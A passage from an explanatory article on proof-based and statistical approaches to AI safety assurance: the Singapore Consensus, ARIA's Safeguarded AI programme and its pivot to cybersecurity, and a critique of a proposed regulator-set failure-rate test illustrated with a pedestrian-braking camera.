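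Easily produced proofs help most where the world model is simple and people can state exactly what they want. Computer security is the best example. "Nobody can log in without valid credentials" is fairly easy to write as a formal specification, and the world model mostly has to describe just the computer itself. In an American military research programme, verified software components withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. The verified components made the helicopter much harder to hack, though the proofs did not show that it would never crash.

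### From gatekeepers to cybersecurity

More than 100 people from 11 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attended the conference that produced the *Singapore Consensus*. Tegmark and Bengio helped to plan it, and Dalrymple contributed. The document lists guaranteed safety by design as a research area, but concludes that, with current models and methods, formal and quantitative verification can't give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. AI has since become far better at writing proofs, but the necessary world models and specifications are still missing.

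Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed the approach with £59 million, through a programme that Dalrymple started. In early 2024, the programme aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and thereby help build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

ARIA has since changed course. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general AI models had improved faster than Dalrymple expected, so there was less reason to train special ones to write proofs. ARIA moved £18 million from that work to open-source tools that teams of AI agents can use for modelling and verification, and dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, says that recent progress has disproved the hypothesis that developers might keep high-risk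 AI from becoming openly available.

Ammann, who now directs the programme with Dalrymple as an adviser, also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. This supports Hatfield-Dodds's third objection. A gatekeeper protects people only from systems that have to pass through it, and anyone can run an openly available model without a gatekeeper.

The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. *ARIA*, Innovate UK Business Connect's notice for applicants, describes awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team for building security-critical software. According to ARIA's article *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, teams work in eight-week sprints so that they can adjust their goals as AI improves.

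The programme is due to end in late 2027. Its list of possible later uses still includes energy grids, medical devices and other physical systems. Ammann also names an unsolved problem raised in the critic's essay, which is how someone who receives a proof can know that it describes the system they are using. For instance, a person using a chatbot over the internet can't see which model is answering.

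### A failure rate set by regulators

Regulators could also set a numerical limit on failures and accept statistical tests as evidence. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, note that the EU's AI Act and similar frameworks require evidence of safety but don't specify an acceptable failure rate or how to test for one. They propose that an authority first publish a maximum failure rate and the range of conditions it covers. Choosing that maximum is a value judgement, like setting a speed limit. The developer then tests the system by sampling, and the system passes if the upper bound on its failure rate is no higher than the published maximum. The test doesn't require access to the weights, and the developer repeats it after every significant update.

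Levy and Perl illustrate this with a camera system that brakes automatically for pedestrians. They borrow aviation's threshold of one failure in a billion hours. The tester takes images in which the network has correctly detected a pedestrian, adds random glare, lens scratches or noise, and records the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer for each altered image. If these scores follow a bell curve, the tester can calculate how often one would be high enough to cause a mistake. The tester then averages the results over all the images and uses Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the margin of error.

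The first step would be an improvement on its own, because it would force a public decision about how much risk is acceptable. The second step can't establish the number in the example. For a margin of one in a billion at 99 per cent confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2.3 billion billion images, and testing them at a million a second would take 73,000 years. The test also measures failures per image, while the threshold is per hour.

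The bell curve doesn't solve this. An event with a probability of one in a billion lies about six standard deviations from the average, and a good fit near the middle of the curve is weak evidence about what happens that far out. Levy and Perl cite a check in which the method's estimates came impressively close to true rates near 94 per cent, within 0.17 percentage points, but an error of that size is 1.7 million times the braking threshold.

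The test also leaves out pedestrians that the network misses in the original images. Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks and conditions outside the approved range, and they present the braking system as an illustration, not a real certification.

With a threshold of 1 in 1,000, a few thousand cases without a mistake would be enough. A regulator could already use such a test for errors that people can correct, such as a wrongly rejected loan application.
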